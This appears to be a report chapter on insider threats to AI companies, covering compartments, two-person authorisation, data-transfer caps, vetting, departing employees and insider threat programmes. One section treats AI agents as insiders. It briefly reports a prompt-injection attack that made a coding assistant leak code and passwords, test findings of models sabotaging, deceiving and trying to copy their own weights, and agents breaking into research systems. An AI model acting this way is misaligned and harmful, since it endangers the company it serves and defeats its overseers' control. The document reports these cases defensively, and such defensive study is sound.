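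Least privilege cannot protect a secret from somebody who needs it for their job. If Ding's work required the data-centre designs, even a perfect permission system would have given him access to them.

### Compartments for projects

Compartments stop an employee who needs one secret from collecting all the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could, for example, separate new architectures from the methods that make finished models cheaper to run, or existing capabilities from future research directions. Where it drew these boundaries would depend on which teams need to work together.

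Compartments reduce the loss from each theft. If 50 people each have a 0.1% chance a year (an invented figure) of being recruited by a spy, the yearly chance that at least one is recruited is 4.9%, with or without compartments. But if the company divides them into five compartments of ten, a recruit can take only about a fifth of the secrets, unless the recruit has access to everything. If five executives and administrators have that access, the company still has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing all its secrets. It should therefore count the people with access to more than one compartment separately, and try hard to reduce their number.

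At ISL3, software enforces the boundaries between compartments and logs what passes between them. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of one compartment's servers cannot decrypt another's files. The RAND team argues that this would confine even a planted employee to one area of research. The claim follows from the design, but no AI company has published a test of it.

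Shared services can undo much of this separation, for example when two compartments store their files in one database or use the same backup system. Researchers who move between compartments also take what they know with them, which is why ISL5 includes cooling-off periods between such moves. Friends from different compartments may also talk about their work over lunch, which encryption can't prevent.

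### Two-person authorisation

A company can enforce a two-person rule through a written procedure or through encryption. The encryption approach, which RAND calls threshold cryptography and places at ISL3, splits a key into shares and requires a minimum number of them to unlock anything. This is stronger because an administrator can override a procedure but cannot supply a share that somebody else holds.

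The 0.1% in the following example is illustrative, not an estimate of how often AI staff are recruited. If each person has a yearly chance p of being recruited, and recruitments are independent, the chance of at least one recruit among n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used earlier for repeated attacks. The chance of at least two is 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1), or roughly p² multiplied by the number of possible pairs.

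| People with access | Chance that one recruit can act alone | Chance that there are two recruits to act together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 0.005% |

Cutting access from 50 people to ten reduces the risk by a factor of about five. Adding a two-person rule for those ten reduces it by a further factor of more than 200. On these assumptions, 50 people under a two-person rule are safer than ten people without one. Risk grows with years of access just as it does with the number of people, so ten people who keep their access for five years carry the same 4.9% risk as 50 people who have it for one year.

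The 0.005% in the table is almost certainly too low, because recruitments are unlikely to be independent. An intelligence service that has chosen a company will approach several people there, as a Saudi official did with Abouammo and Alzabarah at Twitter. A recruit can bring in a friend, and colleagues may share a political cause or a grievance after layoffs. If a recruit had even a 5% chance of persuading one of the others to help, the yearly risk for ten people would be about 0.05%, ten times the figure in the table.

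Careless approval is probably a bigger problem than conspiracy. If the approver accepts one request in five without reading it, and a dishonest colleague submits ten improper requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. That brings the yearly risk back up to about 0.9%. Some of the refusals might raise suspicion, but only if somebody records them and asks about them. Approvers are more likely to be careless if they receive many requests a day or do not understand the work well enough to judge them. The rule therefore suits rare actions, such as copying a full set of weights, much better than routine ones.

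The US National Security Agency (NSA) offers a rare public record of how a two-person rule works in practice. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, took large numbers of classified files in 2013, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed part of the security programme that followed and found that the agency had not consistently secured the server racks in its data centres and machine rooms, or effectively reduced the number of people with special access. Officials could not show how many such people there had been at the start because they no longer had the spreadsheet containing the count. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency was still not applying two-person access controls properly in its data centres and equipment rooms.

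This is one government agency's record, and an AI company with a few well-designed systems might do better. But the NSA had money, legal powers and a recent disaster to motivate it, and it was still failing to apply the rule correctly five years later. A company that adopts the rule should assume that parts of it will not work until somebody has checked them.

A two-person rule also does little to protect knowledge. It can control who opens a document, but an engineer who has read it can repeat the contents without anyone's approval.

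### Limits on outgoing data

A company can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. The cap has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers, but these are small. If a service produces 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it needs 400 kilobytes a second. With the cap set at that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 29 days to leave. Using the whole allowance would block the model's answers and customers would complain on the first day, so a thief who took only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need about 290 days.

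These figures are illustrative. A thief might shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing the weights at lower precision, with some loss of quality, and that would cut the 29 days to about a week. A busier service needs a higher cap, so a thief could hide more stolen data in its normal traffic. The cap also has to cover every outgoing network link, including those used for backups and for moving models between data centres, and it cannot stop someone from stealing a storage drive.

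Nevo recommends combining such limits with vetted interfaces, so that staff can use the weights but not copy them. Employees who need freer access would work on a network with no outside connection.

Caps on transfer speed do almost nothing to protect insights. A three-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the cap in the example in less than a hundredth of a second. To protect text and code, a company has to check what data is leaving as well as how much. At ISL3 it would block removable drives and restrict screenshots, printing and copying to outside applications. At ISL4 the operating system would tag sensitive files, pass the tag on to anything made from them, and refuse to write tagged data to unapproved locations. None of these measures stops someone from photographing a screen with a phone, so the company also needs physical controls on the room.

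### Separate machines for sensitive work

When an employee uses one laptop for email, browsing and secret research, a bad link or faulty browser extension can expose the research. RAND's second level for weights requires them to be stored only on servers, never on laptops. The same rule cannot fully apply to insights, because people need somewhere to write and discuss them. At ISL3, staff may not use personal devices for AI research, and they do general browsing in a separate environment. ISL4 also requires work with the most sensitive insights to be done on networks that have no physical connection to the internet.

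Even an isolated network needs software updates, new data and a way to take results out, and each transfer gives attackers an opportunity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a report by the security company ESET that identified 17 malicious software frameworks that used USB devices to attack isolated networks. Inconvenient transfers also create a risk. If moving a file onto the separate machine takes an hour, some people will keep a second copy on their ordinary one, and the company will then have two copies to protect. The separate machines should have enough computing power, and a quick enough route for approved transfers, that people choose to work on them.

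### Rooms, and searches for listening devices

The cheapest physical measures limit what people can see. At ISL3, the company checks the lines of sight into rooms used for sensitive work, covers or removes windows where necessary, and has staff lock away papers and clear whiteboards. At ISL4, staff leave phones, watches and personal laptops outside, use only wired connections, hold the most sensitive conversations in soundproof rooms, and are searched on the way out. Fingerprint or similar checks at the door record who went in and when.

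Meeting-room equipment also needs attention, since much of it contains microphones and cameras that an intruder could use to spy. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws that could have allowed covert monitoring through Crestron touch panels, which were then common in conference rooms and hotels. The RAND catalogue also includes an experiment in which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a vibrating bag of crisps. Few companies need to defend against the second method, but any company can list the devices in its meeting rooms.

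Radio sensors can pick up a hidden transmitter, and a network scan can reveal an unknown device on the office Wi-Fi. Both may miss a recorder that stores sound on a memory card and never transmits, so somebody also has to look behind the furniture, as OpenAI's staff did when they found the recorder that Alfozan allegedly planted.

The interval between searches limits how well they can work. With a search every 30 days, a device planted at a random time stays in place for 15 days on average if the search always finds it. If each search has only a 50% chance of finding it, the average rises to 45 days. An insider who knows the timetable can avoid detection by removing the device the evening before a search and putting it back the next day. Unannounced searches at irregular times remove that advantage with little extra effort. A company can also search a room shortly before an important meeting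 and keep it locked until the meeting starts.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether soundproofing and shielded rooms are worth their cost. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered these measures essential against states. Each group was probably generalising from the attacks it knew. Attacks on computers leave records that companies can study, whereas a successful listening device is usually known only to the service that planted it. It seems sensible for most AI companies to start with searches, locked meeting rooms and a ban on phones in a few places, and to build shielded rooms only if they expect to be a priority target for a capable state.

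### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a model that can use software to complete a task, for example by opening files and running programs. Companies give these agents access to their systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that an agent with authorised access should therefore count as an insider. Most of the US government policies they reviewed define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those definitions may not cover agents. Their memo concerns government agencies, but an AI company whose staff run thousands of agents on its own code also needs an insider threat programme that covers them.

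An agent can cause a leak in several ways. A dishonest employee can use it as a search tool, as prosecutors allege Alfozan did to learn about executives' meetings. An outsider can hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used this attack on GitHub's coding assistant to extract code and passwords from private repositories. The agent may also act in ways nobody asked for. Pistillo and colleagues list sabotage, deception and attempts by models to copy their own weights, but note that most of this behaviour appeared in controlled tests and may not carry over to ordinary use. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face by combining several weaknesses, including passwords that had leaked online, as Help Net Security reported in August 2026.

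Speed is the main difference between an agent and a human user. Suppose a code base has 10 million lines. A person who reads 1,000 lines an hour would need about five working years to read it, while an agent that reads 10,000 lines a minute would need about 17 hours. In the past, a large and badly organised code base gave some protection, because an employee with permission to open everything could not realistically find the valuable parts. An agent removes that protection even if permissions stay the same.

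The same controls apply to AI agents, with some adjustments. Each agent should have its own account, so that the logs show what it did and for whom. It should be able to open only what both its task and its user require. If an assistant can search the whole company's files and only its instructions stop it from revealing secrets to certain users, those users may get around the instructions with a clever question, so the system has to filter the files before the model sees them. A model trained on one compartment's documents may also reproduce them for people in another, so RAND's ISL2 benchmark calls for a review before anyone trains a model on material containing insights. At ISL4, developers working with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers.

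Agents should also have limits on how many files they can read in an hour and how long their permissions last. These limits are easier to set for agents than for people, because people may resent them and an agent's task usually has a defined end. Under a two-person rule, the approver should be a human rather than a second agent. Two copies of one model are far from independent, since a hidden instruction that deceives one will often deceive the other. An agent could usefully check requests before the human sees them, but the human should still decide.

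### What AI companies have done

Anthropic reported in May 2025 on activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the company's own standard for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. It said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems holding them. The controls were mainly meant to stop capable attackers outside government, and the standard explicitly excluded protection against sophisticated insiders. The report is the company's own account and gives little basis for judging how well the controls work, but it shows that a leading developer considered two of the controls discussed here practical enough to use.

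OpenAI's record is more mixed. In July 2025 the press reported that the company had added restrictions after fears of foreign espionage. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, a Russian summary of those reports, said only vetted employees could discuss the o1 model during its development, and only in some parts of the office. The company kept critical systems offline, used fingerprint scans at some doors, and blocked outside internet connections unless somebody had approved them. These measures resemble parts of RAND's ISL3 and ISL4, at least for selected projects.

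In a November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had stored most of its code in a single shared repository. Anybody who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation had been on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Some employees had warned senior leaders and the board about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

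OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also said that it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five sources confirmed. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI tightly restricted access to a few projects and left the rest broadly open. That would be a reasonable policy if the company had ranked its assets well, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. The sources are anonymous and partly describe past practice. However, OpenAI did not deny in its reply that a single repository exposed many projects to people who did not need them.

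Broad internal access also makes attacks from outside more damaging, as two intrusions at OpenAI show. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that, according to OpenAI, were open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. A stolen account would have exposed much less if each employee had been able to open only a few projects. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

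### The cost of secrecy to research

One argument for openness inside a company is that it helps research. AI grew out of universities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Restricting each team's work to its own members would hide failed experiments that might solve another team's problem. It would also reduce the number of people who could spot a mistake. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that because competition is so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

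RAND's report gives the fullest description of what staff would have to put up with. It follows a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer | Other changes to daily work |
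|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Security training; sharing only with those who need the work |
| ISL3 | A researcher in the other compartment writes a summary without the recipe, and a logged channel delivers it | No personal devices or USB drives; clear desks; spot checks; separate confidentiality agreements |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | No phones in secure rooms; searches on leaving; approval for foreign travel and publications; remote work only from approved sites |
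| ISL5 | She does not know who works on the recipe; an administrator passes on her request, and staff hand over the answer on a physical drive | No remote work; government-style clearance; travel restrictions; possibly living on site |

Chen gets a usable answer at every level, but from ISL2 upwards she never sees the recipe. For a precise question like hers, the main drawback is delay. The restrictions do more harm when she doesn't know what to ask, because she can't notice that another team's method would solve her problem if she has never heard of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment is particularly hard on AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. They judge that ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden and that people would start to notice the constraints at ISL3, but nobody has measured how much any of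 the levels slows AI research.

The experts they consulted largely agreed that strong security was needed and would be costly, but disagreed on whether it was worth the cost. The disagreement is therefore partly about the value of the secrets. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that compartments waste 5% of the time of 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, for a total of $50 million a year. If compartments halve a 10% yearly chance of a $500 million theft, they save an expected $25 million a year, which is less than they cost. But if most of the value lies in a few secrets that 100 people work on, compartments for those people alone would cost $5 million a year and keep most of the saving.

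All of those figures are invented, but their exact size doesn't much affect the conclusion that compartments are most worthwhile for protecting a small number of valuable, long-lasting secrets, and are poor value for everything else. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which would justify spending more than a company would choose to spend in its own interest. But Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security when its rivals do not will fall behind them, so even managers who accept the case for compartments may wait for others to move first.

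ISL3 seems a reasonable target for protecting a leading developer's most valuable insights. RAND notes that defence contractors and other regulated firms already follow comparable rules, and the level covers the insiders and criminal groups such a developer should expect. ISL4 is harder to justify across a whole company, but one or two projects could adopt parts of it, such as phone-free rooms and a second approval for the most sensitive files. A company that thinks it may eventually need more than ISL3 has to start early, because secure buildings and clearance systems can take years to set up.

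## Hiring, vetting and departures

After a company limits how many people can reach its secrets, it has to decide whom to trust with the remaining access. Vetting informs that decision by examining a person's identity, history and outside ties. Employers tend to do most of it before someone starts work, but Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. Martin used to run Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advised companies on security. The Centre's 2013 study of about 120 insider cases classed only 6% as deliberate infiltration, while in 76% the insider acted on their own initiative.

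If those proportions held at AI companies, a perfect test of applicants' intentions would stop about one case in 17. The true share of infiltrators may be higher, because an agent prepared by an intelligence service is harder to catch than an aggrieved employee. Even so, vetting only applicants probably addresses the smaller part of the problem.

### What each check can show

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
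|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, compared with the person | An applicant using somebody else's name | Anyone applying under their own name |
| Criminal, education and employment records | Convictions, invented qualifications, false job histories | Thefts that an earlier employer never noticed or settled quietly |
| Finances, foreign contacts and travel | Debts or relationships that a recruiter could exploit | Ties that left no record; pressure that begins later |
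| Conflict-of-interest declaration | Second jobs, investments, gifts and offers that an honest person discloses | Whatever a dishonest person leaves out |
| Repeated vetting | New debts, roles or contacts since the last check | A change of mind that leaves no outward trace |

Ordinary commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field that RAND researchers wrote with security specialists from several companies. Most people who steal AI secrets are probably well-qualified engineers with no criminal record when they apply, so these checks would find little to object to.

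Some employers add psychological tests. Martin and Mercer report evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour at work. The difference is too small to justify rejecting an individual, since almost no one with these traits will ever steal anything.

A conflict-of-interest declaration has some value even when an employee lies on it. Ding told Google nothing about his companies in China and would presumably have left them off a form too, but a false answer gives an employer grounds to act without having to prove theft. Security staff can also check some answers against company registers and press releases. The form should ask about unpaid roles and job offers as well as paid work, and employees should update it whenever their circumstances change.

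### False identities and the North Korean remote workers

Identity checks matter most for remote jobs. The US government says that North Korea has thousands of programmers working abroad or online to earn money for the state, many under false names. Typically, the programmer, who often lives in China or Russia, applies with a real American's name and social security number and has an accomplice in the United States. A background check on that name finds no problems, because the American has done nothing wrong.

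The employer then posts a laptop to the accomplice's address. The accomplice plugs it in beside many others, in what is called a laptop farm, and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. To the employer, the logins appear to come from an ordinary American home. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

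Video interviews do not reliably stop North Koreans from getting hired under false identities. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a firm that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean for its AI team after four video interviews, a background check and calls to referees. The applicant's photograph was a stock image altered with AI. KnowBe4 found out when its monitoring software flagged malware on the new hire's laptop. Its staff isolated the machine within about half an hour, and the company said it had lost no data. Amazon caught another North Korean, hired by a contractor, partly because keystrokes from the worker's laptop took more than a tenth of a second to arrive, which was too long for someone typing in the United States.

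In both cases, monitoring caught someone the hiring process had passed. Catching these workers only after they are hired is risky for an AI company, because some of them copy code and demand money for its return. In June 2025 the Justice Department said one group had accessed export-controlled military data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

The checks most likely to work tie a physical person to the claimed identity and the work laptop. A new employee can collect the laptop in person, while somebody compares their face with their identity document and with a recording or photograph from the interviews. If an in-person meeting is impossible, the company can refuse to ship equipment to an address that differs from the one on the application. It can also block remote-control software and check whether several applicants share a telephone number or bank account.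 It should call referees on numbers it has found itself, and require staffing agencies to apply the same checks to contractors.

These recommendations follow from how the schemes work and resemble the FBI's advice, but nobody has published a trial of how many impostors each recommendation stops. An in-person meeting should stop nearly all applicants who cannot enter the country, unless they send a stand-in. It does not stop an insider who applies under their own name, as Ding, Li and Alfozan apparently did.

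### Vetting after the first day

Companies can repeat checks at fixed intervals or when someone's circumstances change. Gekker and colleagues recommend both, with a new check whenever a person's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Fixed intervals alone work badly at a young company. If staff stay for three years on average and the company vets them every five, most will leave before their second check. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years, but has largely replaced this with continuous automated searches of criminal, financial and travel records.

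A private company has no access to many of those records and would need consent to search others. But it can renew declarations every year, talk to employees before they join a more sensitive project, and make it easy to report an approach from a stranger or an attempt at blackmail. An employee with gambling debts is more likely to mention them if they expect the company to help than if they expect to lose their job. The debts are more dangerous if only a foreign intelligence officer knows about them.

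Job dissatisfaction is a weak signal of insider theft. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues at CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 48 thefts that led to prosecutions in the United States. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011) reports signs of dissatisfaction in only 23% of the cases, often after the employer had refused a raise, promotion or transfer. Many honest employees are also unhappy about their pay.

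### Security clearances for AI staff

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. Gekker and colleagues propose extending clearances, or similar background investigations, to people at AI companies who handle model weights, secret techniques and other sensitive material. Investigators would look at finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and might use a polygraph. Lying to them can be a crime, whereas an employee who lies to an employer usually risks only being fired.

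Government vetting of AI developers' staff could take two forms. The government could give full security clearances to staff in sensitive roles and facility clearances to their companies. Or it could run only selected checks, such as a search for known links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing clearances. Selected checks would still draw on what the government already knows about an applicant's contacts, which a company cannot find out for itself. Full clearances would also let staff read classified warnings about attacks on their company and work on classified contracts.

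Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that strict vetting can slow research, leave work dependent on a few cleared people, and put off talented applicants. Full clearances are normally open only to American citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of the people now doing the work. Waiting for vetting to finish also costs money. Suppose an investigation takes six months and a researcher who costs $1 million a year is half as useful until it ends. The company then loses $250,000 of work per hire. The total would be $5 million for the 20 people who can copy a full set of weights, which might be acceptable, but $250 million for 1,000 researchers.

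The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked it tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Several of the researchers who wrote it up disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, though the services they list do not include vetting. The researchers support the proposal partly by citing Ding, whom they describe as stealing for China's benefit, but the judge has since thrown out the convictions that depended on that claim.

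A tailored check for a small number of roles seems the better version. It would bring most of the intelligence benefit, and the company could keep employing non-citizens who passed it in those roles. It would need new legal authority, and rules that let a rejected employee contest a mistake.

### Evidence that vetting prevents theft

Direct evidence is scarce. Martin and Mercer, who favour personnel security and have long experience of it, concede that many of its practices rest on "limited evidence on their effectiveness". They add that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of who will become an insider.

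Even intensive government vetting sometimes fails. Snowden had a top-secret clearance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the science of the polygraph and concluded that it was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. A 1988 US law bars most private employers from using it on applicants.

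These failures do not show that vetting is useless, because nobody knows how many would-be spies investigators have turned away, or how many never applied because they expected a thorough check. A proper test would compare similar organisations with and without vetting over many years, but insider theft is so rare that even a large study might not detect an effect. Confidence in a check should therefore depend on how specific it is. There is good reason to believe that inspecting a document in person exposes impostors, but much less reason to believe that an interview about someone's loyalties can predict what they will do three years later.

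### Nationality

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in October 2026, several Trump administration officials regard technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees pass secrets to Beijing.

The security argument applies even to loyal Chinese employees, because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work and the authorities can put pressure on relatives in China. An employee who dislikes the government could still give in to a threat against a parent. Some past cases also fit the argument. In 12 of the 48 thefts that Moore and colleagues examined in 2011, the insider meant to benefit a foreign government or company, and the researchers thought that loyalty to a native country had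 outweighed loyalty to the employer.

The other 36 thefts, three-quarters of the sample, had no such purpose. The figure of 12 also does not show that foreign staff steal more often, because the researchers did not know how many foreign nationals worked at the affected companies and never stole anything. Even if the risk were several times higher for one nationality, almost everyone of that nationality would still be honest. A foreign service that cannot place its own citizens can recruit Americans instead, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter with Abouammo.

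American law limits how a company can take nationality into account. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin. It exempts jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or presidential order, but a company's own security concerns do not qualify. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately prohibits most discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. People on temporary work visas lack that protection, though Title VII still covers them. Employers may not demand extra proof of the right to work from someone because of their citizenship or national origin, so a company that tightens its identity checks should tighten them for every new employee.

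Export-control law, by contrast, can require a company to consider nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. This "deemed export" rule covers some work on advanced chips, but does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed model weights, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

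Employers can easily restrict hiring more than export rules require. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum on the mistaken ground that export law excluded them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. A company can reduce this risk by first identifying which technology needs a licence, then either applying for one or restricting access to that technology for the people the rule covers.

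The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the main recent example of a search for spies that focused on one country. It was meant to counter economic espionage, and some of its cases were serious. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors also pursued academics over undisclosed Chinese funding, and several of those cases collapsed. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. About 88% of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and roughly a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

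When the department ended the programme, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said that he had seen no sign of racial bias in its decisions, but that it had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 and reported that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may not do so. They also found that more scientists of Chinese origin had moved abroad since 2018, although the pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the increase.

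AI companies have more to lose from such departures than most employers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but a company that stopped hiring Chinese researchers would rule out a large share of the field, and some of those people would work for its Chinese competitors instead.

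On this evidence, a blanket restriction by nationality seems likely to do more harm than good. It would keep out many valuable and honest people, probably break the law, and leave the company exposed to everyone else. A company can address the real concern about coercion more directly by asking everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about foreign government contacts, outside jobs and relatives who might come under pressure, and by giving them someone to call if they receive a threat. Employees who feel under suspicion because of where they were born are less likely to report one.

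### When departing employees take data

In the 48 cases from 2011, 56% of the thieves stole at least some material within a month of resigning, and 29% began more than a month before they left. In 79% of cases the material came from the thief's own area of responsibility, and in 48% the thief had helped to develop it. Many seem to have felt that the material was partly theirs. Among those who acted mainly alone, 37% had no particular plan for the material and took it in case it was ever useful.

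Two years later, the CERT group looked more closely at timing in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013). Of 93 thefts, they found 26 in which the insider stole before leaving, the employer discovered it afterwards, and the records gave exact dates for the last theft and the departure. They fitted a curve to the gaps between those dates, which puts the share of last thefts within n days of departure at about 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^n.

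| Days before departure that the company reviews | Share of last thefts in that period |
|---|---|
| 14 | 25% |
| 30 | 46% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 130 | 93% |

The researchers' own simulation gave 70% for 60 days. The first row matters most for a company whose staff give two weeks' notice. If security staff start watching only when somebody resigns, about three-quarters of these last thefts will already have happened.

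The percentages are uncertain because they come from a small sample of 26 cases, all of which ended up in American courts, and a statistical test showed that the curve fitted the data poorly. The table also gives the share of thefts that a reviewer would have a chance to notice, so if the reviewer recognised only half of them as suspicious, a 60-day review would catch about 35%. Moore and colleagues also assumed that most of the harm happens after the thief leaves, which is reasonable for someone taking files to a new job but wrong for a spy who stays.

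### An exit procedure

The CERT findings support reviewing people's past activity on the day they give notice. Human resources staff tell the security team that day, and the team checks the previous 60 days of downloads, uploads, printing and emails to personal accounts. For people who could reach the most valuable assets, 130 days would be better. The company has to keep its logs at least that long, and since storage is cheap, it may as well keep them for a year or more. Ding's uploads to his personal account ended about eight months before he left, so even a 130-day review would have missed them, though it could have caught his final download. A review on the day Li resigned would have covered the transfer that xAI says took place three days earlier and that it found two weeks later.

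Security staff often cannot tell a normal download from a theft, because an engineer handing over work has good reasons to open many files. They should compare the activity with the employee's past pattern, then ask whoever is responsible for the data whether it makes sense. They should also look for recent requests for more access. One woman in the 2011 cases asked to join a special project with highly sensitive information weeks before she left the country with a company laptop and many documents. The company should review everyone with the same access in the same way, so that a review does not amount to an accusation.

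Access to the most sensitive systems can end on the day of notice if the person does not need it to hand over their work. All other access should end at a fixed hour on the last day. The list of access to remove has to include badges, devices, remote logins, shared passwords the person knows, and any AI agents or automated jobs running under their name. Somebody should then try the old login to confirm that it fails, since Apple alleges that a former engineer's login still worked. Contractors need the same procedure, and their managers have to start it because human resources may not be told when a contract ends.

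Dismissals leave no notice period in which to review the person's activity, so the company should do this before the dismissal meeting if it can, and cut off access during the meeting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added material on involuntary separations to its insider threat guide in 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Large layoffs are harder because hundreds of reviews fall due at once. The company should then use its ranking of assets to decide whom to review first.

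At the exit interview, somebody should restate what the person leaving may not take or disclose, naming the projects and techniques. A general reminder about confidential information helps little when researchers are unsure which of their ideas belong to the company. The person should return all devices and confirm in writing that they have kept no copies in personal accounts. The review should still go ahead after they sign, because a signature does not rule out theft. In 44% of the 2011 cases, the thief had disregarded an agreement about intellectual property. That figure leaves out everyone who signed an agreement and kept to it, so it does not measure how often agreements fail.

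The obligations should also be lawful and limited. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and federal law protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government to report a suspected crime. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that had threatened to take vested shares from former staff who criticised the company. Such terms do little to protect a training method and give departing employees a reason to distrust the rest of the procedure.

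In 2013 Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried the review they published in 2011. They wanted to test it inside companies but expected difficulty, because thefts are rare and closer scrutiny can lead to false accusations. The review is still one of the better-supported measures, because it covers a short period in which a good part of the known thefts took place. Security staff should keep a departing employee's laptop untouched for a few months before reissuing it, because wiping it would destroy evidence the company might need if a theft comes to light later.

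## Running an insider threat programme

An insider threat programme gives one team the job of looking for signs of theft all year round. Exit reviews cover only people who have decided to leave, so a company needs year-round checks to notice an engineer who is months away from resigning or a spy who intends to stay. The evidence is usually spread across several departments. For example, security staff can see that an engineer downloaded a large folder, personnel staff know that she has just missed a promotion, and only her manager knows whether her project needed the folder. The team has to combine this information quickly, without collecting more about people than it needs.

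An insider threat programme can fail when colleagues don't report all they know. In 2022 and early 2023 Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of his unit had known of as many as four occasions when he looked at or took notes on intelligence he did not need. A few of them kept the full details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that a full report could have ended the leak months earlier.

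### Who runs the programme

Much of the published advice comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issued its voluntary Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in 2020 and revised it on 9 September 2026. According to Security Today, CISA recommends a governance group with members from physical security, human resources, information technology, legal and privacy teams. In January 2026 the agency published advice on assembling such a group for operators of critical infrastructure. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes it as relevant to other organisations too. The advice has four stages (plan, organise, execute and maintain), and CISA wants the group to work within the organisation's existing structure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*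 reports.

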